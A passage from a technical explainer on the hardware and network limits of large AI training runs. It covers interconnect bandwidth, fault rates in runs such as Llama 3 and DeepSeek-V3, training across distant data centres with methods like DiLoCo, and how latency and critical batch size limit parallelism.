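*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a similar condition for the traffic between experts. Sending a token to an expert takes 1 byte per number and returning the result takes 2, so the traffic is 3 bytes times the width of the token's row. The expert's arithmetic is 6 FLOP times that width times the expert's inner width. Dividing the arithmetic by the traffic cancels the row's width and leaves 2 FLOP per byte for each unit of inner width. The experts in DeepSeek's larger V4 model have an inner width of 3,072, so the network can keep up as long as the GPU does no more than 6,144 FLOP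 for each byte its links can carry.

A GB200 at its 8-bit peak does about 5,600 FLOP per byte of one-way NVLink bandwidth, so its links are fast enough to hide this traffic. Rubin does about 11,700, so it could hide the traffic only at up to half of its 8-bit peak. On an H100 that sent the tokens over a 50 GB/s network card, the limit would be 15% of the peak. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that bandwidth beyond the threshold brings diminishing returns, and urges chip designers to balance bandwidth with compute. That advice is sensible for GPUs with Blackwell's ratio of compute to bandwidth, but Rubin would need faster links to hide this traffic at its 8-bit peak.

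Some traffic is easier to hide behind computation than other traffic. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPUs at Meta often have to wait for all of the tensor-parallel traffic, because the next calculation needs its results. Pipeline and expert traffic is partly hidden, and data-parallel traffic is often well hidden even though it is the largest. Hidden traffic still takes resources from computation, because the processors that handle communication cannot do arithmetic at the same time and the transfers use some of the GPU's HBM bandwidth.

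### Larger clusters with the same batch

When a developer adds copies without enlarging the batch, each copy processes fewer tokens but still receives 280 GB per update. The table shows the effect for a batch of 4 million tokens, with eight H100s per copy running at 40% of their peak.

| GPUs | Tokens per copy | Arithmetic per step | Gradient and weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 31,000 | 4.1 s | 0.7 s |
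| 4,096 | 7,800 | 1.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 8,192 | 3,900 | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 16,384 | 2,000 | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |

Beyond about 6,000 GPUs, transferring data between them takes longer than the arithmetic, so adding more GPUs does not make a training step faster. Adding network cards along with the GPUs does not help, because each copy of the model has the same network traffic but less arithmetic to do.

The other methods have a similar problem. If a developer spreads a layer over more GPUs with tensor parallelism, each GPU's arithmetic falls faster than its traffic. On 72 Rubin GPUs, a token's arithmetic would take about 3.6 microseconds per GPU at 40% of the peak, and even one exchange per layer would take about 3.5 microseconds. Adding pipeline stages increases idle time unless the number of microbatches grows too.

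Combining the methods slows the growth in traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the total traffic in a cluster that trains a dense model with a fixed batch size. Traffic from data parallelism grows in proportion to the number of copies of the model, and traffic from pipeline parallelism grows in proportion to the number of stages. Traffic from tensor parallelism grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs in each group, if the developer splits each weight matrix along both dimensions. The way to make a large cluster 16 times larger with the least added traffic is therefore to double the copies, double the stages and quadruple the GPUs in each tensor-parallel group. Total traffic then only doubles, whereas it would grow 16-fold with data parallelism alone.

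This calculation treats all links as equally fast. On real hardware, tensor parallelism has low communication overhead only inside the scale-up domain, so a developer cannot keep quadrupling it. But the general advice holds, and it also applies to sharding. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the developers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, expanded training from 16 to 60 servers with NVIDIA B200 GPUs. With the model fully sharded, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per GPU. To recover the lost throughput, the developers tuned a hybrid sharding scheme, which divides the model within smaller groups of GPUs and keeps a copy in each group, so that the frequent exchanges cover shorter distances.

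### From 8 GPUs to 72

The size of the scale-up domain determines how much tensor and expert traffic a developer can keep off the slower network. For years the domain was a single server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation extended it to a rack of 72 GPUs. The table gives speeds in one direction.

| System | GPUs in the domain | Inside it, per GPU | Outside it, per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
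| H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 9 |
| H800 server | 8 | 200 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 4 |
| MI300X server | 8 | About 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 9 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | 225 GB/s | 7 |

Speeds outside the domain depend on the network cards the operator installs. The GB300 row describes one 2026 cluster whose network cards were no faster per GPU than those in H100 clusters in 2024, although the GB300 GPU's 16-bit arithmetic is more than twice as fast as the H100's.

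NVIDIA's domains contain switches, so any two GPUs can use their full NVLink speed. AMD's MI300X instead has a separate 64 GB/s link to each of the seven other GPUs in its server, so it reaches 450 GB/s only when it exchanges data with all of them. Anthony and colleagues therefore recommend either spreading a parallelism method over the whole server or not using it there.

Some recent large clusters still have small domains. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models on 12,288 GPUs in servers of eight. Each server had 1,600 gigabits per second of network bandwidth, or 25 GB/s per GPU. Google's TPUs have for years formed domains of thousands of chips, up to 9,216 in the Ironwood generation, with optical switches that can rearrange the connections between blocks of chips. The drawback of that size is that each TPU has direct links to only a few neighbours, so data often has to pass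 through other chips.

### Optical links and custom networks

Electrical cables can carry the fastest signals only a few metres, which is why NVIDIA's 72 GPUs sit in one rack. Between racks, clusters mostly use optical fibre, with a plug-in module at each end that converts electrical signals to light. Co-packaged optics moves that conversion into the same package as the chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it to hardware makers as a way to get more bandwidth for less energy, but DeepSeek's own cluster did not depend on it. So far, optics has been most useful for covering longer distances, which lets developers connect more chips and more buildings, though at speeds far below those inside a rack.

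Custom network layouts have mainly made clusters cheaper. DeepSeek built eight separate networks, called planes, and connected each of the eight GPUs in a server to a different one. This layout can connect up to 16,384 GPUs with two layers of switches, while a conventional design of that size needs three. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs $4,390 per GPU, compared with $7,500 for three layers, a saving of about 9% of an H100's launch price. DeepSeek-V3 trained about as fast on this design, at 19.93 seconds per step, as on the same cluster rewired as a single network, at 19.95 seconds.

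Anthony and colleagues used another layout with fewer switches, in which GPUs in the same position in their servers share a network. This layout is slightly slower than a conventional network unless the software avoids sending data between positions. They still found that 400 gigabits per second per GPU was comfortably enough to hide gradient traffic behind computation, except for extremely small models.

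### Llama 3 405B

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on up to 16,384 H100s. The developers matched each form of parallelism to the links it needed. They kept tensor parallelism within each eight-GPU server, used a pipeline of 16 stages, and applied data parallelism, which tolerates slow links best, across the rest of the cluster. For training on long texts, they added context parallelism, which divides each text among several GPUs.

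| GPUs | Copies of the model | Text length in tokens | FLOP/s per GPU | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 8,192 | 430 × 10^12 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 128 | 8,192 | 400 × 10^12 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 131,072 | 380 × 10^12 | 38% |

Doubling the cluster made training about 1.86 times as fast. Meta attributes the shortfall to the batch size staying at 16 million tokens, which meant each copy of the model processed 16 texts per step instead of 32 and had fewer microbatches to fill the pipeline. The idle-time formula fits this explanation well. If each text was one microbatch and each GPU held eight separate groups of layers, the idle fraction would have risen from 5.5% to 10.5%, enough to reduce MFU from 43% to just under 41%.

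Network bandwidth was probably not the cause. Each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters. With 32-bit gradients and 16-bit weights, it would have received about 19 GB per step, which takes 0.4 seconds at full speed. The network was slower between pods, the groups of 3,072 GPUs that made up the cluster. If every GPU sent data to another pod at once, each would get only a seventh of its normal bandwidth. Even then, receiving 19 GB would take under three seconds, and the whole step took about six.

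Clusters of this size can exceed 43% MFU. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 55.2% for MegaScale, a training system from the Chinese company ByteDance, when it trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs.

MFU leaves out the time when the cluster is not training. Over 54 days, Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Because all the GPUs work in step, one faulty chip can force the whole job to restart.

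| Cause | Share of unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 30.1% |
| Faulty HBM | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 7.6% |

Faulty HBM stopped the run 72 times, twice as often as switches and cables did. At that rate, a single GPU's memory would fail about once in 34 years, but the run used 16,384 GPUs, so it had a memory fault every 18 hours. Automated recovery still kept the cluster doing useful training more than 90% of the time, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

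### How DeepSeek-V3 hid its expert traffic

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. The two chips do 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed, but the H800 has less than half the NVLink bandwidth, so DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism. It used 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, which sent much of the expert traffic across the network. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication took about as long as the arithmetic. If DeepSeek had not overlapped the two, the GPUs would have spent about half their time waiting.

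DeepSeek reduced the traffic first. It divided the 256 experts in each layer into eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs inside. NVLink delivers 160 GB/s in practice, compared with 50 GB/s for the network. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the data in that direction. The results came back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy.

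A schedule called DualPipe hid most of the remaining communication behind computation. It feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, so that a GPU always has one in its forward pass and another in its backward pass. The work on each consists of computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, doing the experts' multiplications and bringing the results back. DualPipe lines up these steps so that the GPU computes on one microbatch while communicating data for the other. Each GPU must hold two copies of its share of the model's parameters, but this takes little extra memory because the experts are spread over so many GPUs.

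Hiding the communication traffic occupied 20 of the H800's 132 processors, about 15% of the chip. The pipeline was also idle for about 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step. Zhao and colleagues report a model FLOPs utilization of 43.7%, or 38.9% counting only the half of the attention scores that a language model uses.

DeepSeek-V3's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is not comparable with Llama 3's, although the two figures look similar. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8-bit numbers but measured MFU against the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. Against the 8-bit peak, the run achieved only about 20%. DeepSeek-V3 is still good evidence that software can make up for low-bandwidth links, though doing so used processors and engineering effort and somewhat restricted how the model routes its tokens.

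### Beam, a run on 72-GPU racks

Larger domains make much of this engineering unnecessary. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, describes a training run with larger domains in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23 billion. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 GB300s. It used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight for smaller jobs and to replace broken GPUs. The expert and attention traffic stayed on NVLink, and only the remaining traffic crossed the 50 GB/s links between racks.

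Even so, the MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly. Reflection counted only the parameters in use and left out attention arithmetic, but that was just 2% of the total, so the counting method explains little of the gap with Llama 3. Measured against the peak for the number format it mainly used, Beam achieved about the same utilization as DeepSeek-V3 and half that of the dense Llama model.

The links between racks may explain part of the shortfall. Beam has 21 times as many parameters as each token uses, so hiding its gradient traffic behind computation takes 21 times as many tokens as for a dense model. At the speed Reflection achieved, that is about 135,000 tokens per copy of the model, or a batch of 13 million tokens if each rack held one copy. This is feasible, since Llama 3 used batches of 16 million tokens, but it leaves little margin, and 32-bit gradients would raise the requirement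 by half.

The run also slowed because a normalisation kernel occupied so many processors that the communication software could not keep up. Reflection replaced the kernel with one that left more processors free, and each step became 10% shorter.

Restarts took up even more time. The run had 103 recoveries, about one every five hours. Training typically resumed after 10 minutes, but it took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. The slow return to full speed lowered the average MFU to 18%. Reflection also measured goodput, the share of time spent on steps that counted towards the final model, at 77% over the whole run. Together, these figures mean the chips delivered about 14% of their peak over the 21.9 days, although Reflection was using the cluster for something else for 1.7 of those days.

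Much of this loss was avoidable. Before the last fifth of the steps, Reflection relaunched the run with better fault detection, different checkpoint intervals and other fixes, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. Forecasters who applied the 14% to future runs would be treating the problems of a company's first large run as a hardware limit.

### Past 100,000 GPUs

Meta's cluster for Llama 4 has more than 100,000 GPUs in several neighbouring buildings. It has more bandwidth over long distances than the Llama 3 cluster had. When all the GPUs send data between zones or buildings at once, each gets 1/2.8 of its normal bandwidth, or about 18 GB/s, compared with 1/7 in the Llama 3 cluster. Delays also grow with distance, and adding bandwidth alone cannot fix this.

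Si and colleagues also rewrote the communication software. NVIDIA's standard library copied data into a buffer on the GPU before sending it, which used processors and HBM bandwidth that the model needed. The new version lets the network card read the data where it is, and limits how much data each GPU has in transit to avoid congesting the switches. It shortened Llama 4 training steps by up to 12%, so at least that much of the step time had gone to communication that the old software did not overlap with computation, or to computation slowed by communication.

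Failures become harder to handle at this size. If GPUs failed as often as in the Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 would have an unexpected interruption about every 30 minutes, and a run that recovered as slowly as Beam's would rarely reach full speed. Meta's new software includes a fault-tolerant way of adding up gradients, so a broken GPU doesn't have to hang the whole job. Good recovery software can also keep losses small, at least on a smaller cluster. ByteDance's ByteRobust kept 9,600 GPUs training productively 97% of the time over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

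## Training across distant data centres

Future training runs may need more electricity than any single site can supply, and would then have to spread across sites hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, by June 2030. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that by 2030 a single campus would have 1 to 5 GW, and a company training across many American sites would have 2 to 45 GW.

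As within a cluster, data parallelism is the best method for the slowest links, so only gradients need to travel between sites.

### Synchronising a trillion parameters

Suppose the sites form a ring, and each passes partial sums of the gradients to both its neighbours. By the time every site has the full sum, each link has carried about one number per parameter in each direction:

bits per second on each link, each way = parameters × bits per number ÷ seconds available

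For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of 16-bit gradients is 16 terabits (2 TB), which each link must carry at every update. If an update takes 5 seconds and the whole transfer can overlap with computation, each link needs 3.2 Tbit/s. If none of it can overlap, the transfer must finish in a quarter of a second to add no more than 5% to the training time, which requires 64 Tbit/s.

| Link | Speed | Time to carry 16 terabits |
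|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 60 Mbit/s | 3 days |
| Enterprise internet connection | 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes |
| One optical channel | 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds |
| One pair of fibres with 64 channels | 51.2 Tbit/s | 0.3 seconds |

An ordinary internet connection is hopeless for this, but a single pair of dedicated fibres is nearly enough even without any overlap.

### Buying enough fibre

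Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a much harder case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites. The sites are near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, are joined by 4,800 km of fibre, and hold about 51,000 racks of GB200s. In 100 days they train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them used for each token, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

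With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each update takes 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI assumes that each link carries 6,000 Tbit/s, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. Sending the gradients then takes about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's travel time through the fibre adds 24 milliseconds. Even if communication did not overlap with computation at all, synchronisation would lengthen the run by less than five days.

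The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total cost.

The batch size is the least certain assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from much smaller runs, and DeepSeek-V3 never used more than 63 million tokens per batch. At that size, the run would need 32 million updates, and the same network would add about 80 days if communication did not overlap with computation. Only nine of those days would come from the signal's travel time. The developer could reduce the other 70 by adding fibre, or avoid much of the delay by continuing to compute while data is in transit.

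Companies have so far disclosed more modest efforts. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, though it is unclear how far apart they were, and split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings. NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network that would let one training run use several distant Azure regions, and it plans for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach multiple gigawatts on its own.

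Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses as large as they can and to split training runs across distant sites only when they have no other option, probably for runs that need more than 10 GW. Long links add points of failure, and a developer laying fibre across state lines needs many permits. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need much more communication. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest current AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

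### DiLoCo: many local steps, then one exchange

Developers can also make do with slower links by communicating less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train by itself for hundreds of steps between exchanges. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for 500 steps, using AdamW as the "inner" optimizer. The copies drift apart.
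3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The result, the "outer gradient", sums up what the site learned in the round.
4. The sites average their outer gradients. Only this step and the next need the long-distance links.
5. An "outer" optimizer applies the average to the shared weights, and every site receives the new version. The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so changes that keep pointing the same way build up.

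Each exchange transfers as much data as one ordinary update, but exchanges happen 500 times less often. Averaging the sites' weights without momentum worked poorly.

The main test used eight workers to train a 150-million-parameter model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A run with smaller batches and eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Going from 8 to 64 workers used eight times as much compute and improved DiLoCo's perplexity only to 14.96.

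The original method still needs a fast link, because the sites exchange the whole model at once and wait for it to arrive. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had the sites exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send changes to the weights as 4-bit numbers. With two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism, and the copies exchanged 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB. Douillard and colleagues calculate that the run would take just under 9 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training.

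For the trillion-parameter model, sending 4-bit changes once every 100 five-second steps would reduce the required bandwidth from 3.2 Tbit/s to 8 Gbit/s, which the enterprise connection in the table could carry.

Some methods compress the data exchanged during training but exchange it just as often. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these, FlexDeMo, was substantially faster than full synchronisation and reached a similar validation loss.

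### What happens to the loss in larger models

DiLoCo changes the training procedure, so it could work at 150 million parameters but fail at a trillion. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with an exchange every 30 steps. The table gives the final loss relative to ordinary data parallelism.

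| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty rises with the number of copies and falls as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, though Charles and colleagues did not tune the two largest models separately. The gain with two copies probably comes from the outer optimizer, since a single copy trained with an outer optimizer also beat ordinary training by 0.2% at 10 billion parameters.

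These small percentages matter because loss falls slowly with compute. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, making up for a 1.1% higher loss takes about 25% more compute, and making up for a 0.3% higher loss takes about 6% more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates, by a rough extrapolation, that training across 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a centralised run.

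### Carrying on when a site fails

In the versions of DiLoCo above, all sites must take part in every exchange, so one failed site can stop the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this dependence. A central program running on CPUs collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. It then sends back updated pieces while the sites keep training. A failed site can rejoin by copying the current state from another site.

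A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight groups of chips averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data parallelism. Results were also comparable for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

The team also simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Goodput was 88% with their method, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop broken chips and continue. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for data parallelism that cannot drop them. Large developers already have software that can drop broken chips, so 58% is the fairer baseline.

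According to the announcement, Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over real long-distance links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

### Runs over the open internet

Smaller companies and volunteers have used similar methods to pool chips over ordinary internet connections. The FLOP figures below come from the 6-FLOP rule.

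| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10^23 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, let anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs join or leave during the training run. Participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each upload from 288 GB, at 32 bits per parameter, to about 2 GB. Each participant kept the changes it had not sent and added most of that remainder to the next round.

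Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. The two models trained on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much training over the internet lowers a model's scores. Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that Llama 2 dates from 2023.

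The run used about a seventh of the compute that Reflection spent on Beam, and about a thousandth of what Epoch AI's 2025 estimates imply for Grok 4, then the largest known run. Some projects have trained models with more parameters, but a high parameter count alone does not make a run frontier-scale. DiLoCoX, for example, trained a 107-billion-parameter model for only 4,000 steps over a simulated 1 Gbit/s link, and 0G describes that run as a proof of concept.

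Memory is also an obstacle for small participants, because DiLoCo requires each one to hold the entire model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* argues that the smallest participant's memory therefore limits the model's size, and that Covenant's requirement of about $50 an hour in GPUs already excludes almost everyone. Counting the outer optimizer's data, DiLoCo takes about 20 bytes per parameter at 32-bit precision, or 20 TB for a trillion parameters. That would nearly fill the HBM of a Vera Rubin rack, which is a small part of a large data centre but far more than a volunteer could supply.

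Erdil, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, thinks the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training on a network of ordinary computers, which he considers almost impossible, but that several small data centres might manage it. Epoch AI is more optimistic about bandwidth and more worried about the supply of chips. In December 2025, the largest active network it found achieved 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of what a frontier data centre could achieve. Training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B supports Epoch AI's view of bandwidth, though a participant with eight B200s is closer to Erdil's small data centre than to an ordinary computer.

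### What distance costs

For a company that owns its data centres, distance adds to the cost of training but does not prevent it at the scales now in prospect. The speed of light in fibre sets a very high ceiling on the size of a run. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that synchronising over an 11,000 km loop of American data centres would take at least 110 milliseconds per update. A 300-day run could still make 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens, that would allow about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the 10 GW run.

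At that run's scale, buying fibre also looks better than using DiLoCo to reduce traffic. Losing 1% of the compute would waste $1.5 billion worth of racks, more than three times the price of the whole network. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training anywhere near that size, so a developer could not be confident of keeping DiLoCo's loss below 1%. DiLoCo makes more sense where a developer can't get the fibre in time, wants to use spare chips at scattered sites, or loses more compute to hardware failures than to DiLoCo's less frequent exchanges.

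## Latency, batch size and the steps that cannot run in parallel

The speed of light limits how quickly distant sites can exchange gradients, and laying more fibre does not change that. Similar delays exist inside a single cluster. Each lasts only microseconds, but hundreds of them occur one after another in every training update.

### Delay and bandwidth

The time a transfer takes has two parts:

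time = latency + bytes ÷ bandwidth

Latency is the fixed delay before a transfer or calculation completes, however little data it involves. A network card with a bandwidth of 50 GB/s and a latency of 5 microseconds takes 5.6 seconds to receive the 280 GB of gradients and weights for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the latency is negligible. One token's row of 8,192 numbers is 16 KB, which takes 0.3 microseconds to send after the 5-microsecond delay. Adding a second card would halve the time for the gradients and weights but save less than 0.2 microseconds on the row.

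Calculations have a fixed delay too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, because the GPU has to start the kernel, fetch the data and finish up. In that time, the chip could multiply two matrices of about 890 by 890 at its peak 16-bit speed, so splitting the work into smaller pieces does not make it finish sooner. They give about 1 microsecond for sending a single message over a low-latency network, and about 10 microseconds for adding up results among eight GPUs over NVLink.

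These delays have little effect on today's training runs because each operation takes much longer than the delays do. When the open model Falcon-180B was trained, for example, a typical matrix multiplication took each A100 about a millisecond. But latency is a harder limit than bandwidth. A cluster that is short of bandwidth still gets faster as the developer adds GPUs, though each GPU does less useful work. Once latency limits the speed of training, adding GPUs no longer increases it.

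### Two chains of steps

Two kinds of steps in training have to happen in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each update starts from the weights the previous update produced. Pipeline parallelism keeps the GPUs busy, but every token in the batch still has to go through all the layers, forward and backward, before the weights can change.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much such a chain limits the gain from more processors. If a share s of a job's time goes to steps that must happen in order, then:

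speed-up from n times as many processors = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the communication that follows it. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, that comes to 320 multiplications and 2.9 milliseconds per update. This is only 0.29% of the one-second step on 1,008 Rubin GPUs, but the share grows with the size of the cluster. The table assumes unlimited bandwidth and an unchanged batch size.

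| GPUs | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1,008 | 1 |
| 10,080 | 9.7 |
| 100,800 | 78 |
| 1,008,000 | 259 |
| Unlimited | 348 |

### What a larger batch buys

A developer can reduce the number of sequential updates by making the batch larger. Ideally, one update on 8 million tokens that shifts the weights twice as far replaces two updates on 4 million tokens each.

This works only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the true gradient, the average over all the data. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so a bigger batch improves it a lot. With a very large batch, any two random batches give almost the same gradient, and doubling the batch mostly wastes compute. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula:

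progress per update = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

In its simplest form, the gradient noise scale is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If it equals 4 million tokens, an update on a batch of 1 million tokens makes 20% of the greatest possible progress. A batch of 4 million makes 50%, 16 million 80% and 64 million 94%.

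Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the tokens and the updates needed to reach a given loss:

tokens needed = fewest possible tokens × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

updates needed = fewest possible updates × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

| Batch, relative to the critical batch size | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Updates, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
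| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of updates. Since compute rises with tokens, a developer who cares about cost would use a much smaller batch.

McCandlish and colleagues predicted that the critical batch size would roughly equal the noise scale. In tests on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, the noise scale matched the largest useful batch size to the nearest order of magnitude. But their derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while language-model developers use Adam and related optimizers.

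Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained checkpoints from the original runs for another 2 billion tokens each at various batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The noise scale underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude, so it is a poor guide for language models, although the general shape of the trade-off has held up better.

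In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). Developers can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model again this way, doubling the batch size twice, and reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates.

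### How the critical batch size grows

Larger runs will need larger batches to finish in the same time. In 2024 there was little direct evidence on how fast the critical batch size grows, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated it from the loss. The closer a model's predictions are to the real distribution of text, the more text it takes to tell the two apart, and so the more tokens it takes to find which way to improve the model. On this argument, the critical size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that better training could remove. Reducible loss falls roughly as the 1/6 power of compute, so the critical size should rise by the same power. A thousand times the compute would then allow a batch only about 3.2 times as large.

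Later experiments suggest that the critical batch size grows mainly because of the amount of data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with Adam. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than ideal scaling would require. Under McCandlish and colleagues' formula, that is a fifth of the size in the table above. When they increased parameters and data together, the critical size grew as the 0.47 power of the parameter count. When they held the data at 3.07 billion tokens and increased only the parameters, the exponent was only 0.087. When they held the model at 302 million parameters and increased only the data, the critical size grew about as much as when they increased both.

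Bergsma, Dey and colleagues confirmed this in *Power Lines* (2025), using hundreds of models and a different training recipe. The critical batch size grew as about the 0.46 power of the training tokens, or the 0.5 power with their largest runs included. Neither loss nor compute predicted it across all their models. A bigger model can lower the loss without raising the critical batch size, so the argument from loss was based on the wrong variable, though its answer is roughly right when model and data grow together.

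Some researchers instead fit the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens. DeepSeek's fit, often cited as evidence that batches can grow quickly, is of this kind. As Bergsma and colleagues quote it, the optimal batch in tokens is 0.292 × compute^0.3271. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used it as an optimistic case for the critical size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted one formula to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of updates:

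loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ batch^β + C ÷ updates^γ

For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch shrinks the third term and enlarges the fourth, and the optimal batch size minimizes the sum. This optimum grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57 and does not depend on model size. The choice need not be exact, because batch sizes within a fourfold range waste no more than about 5% of the compute.

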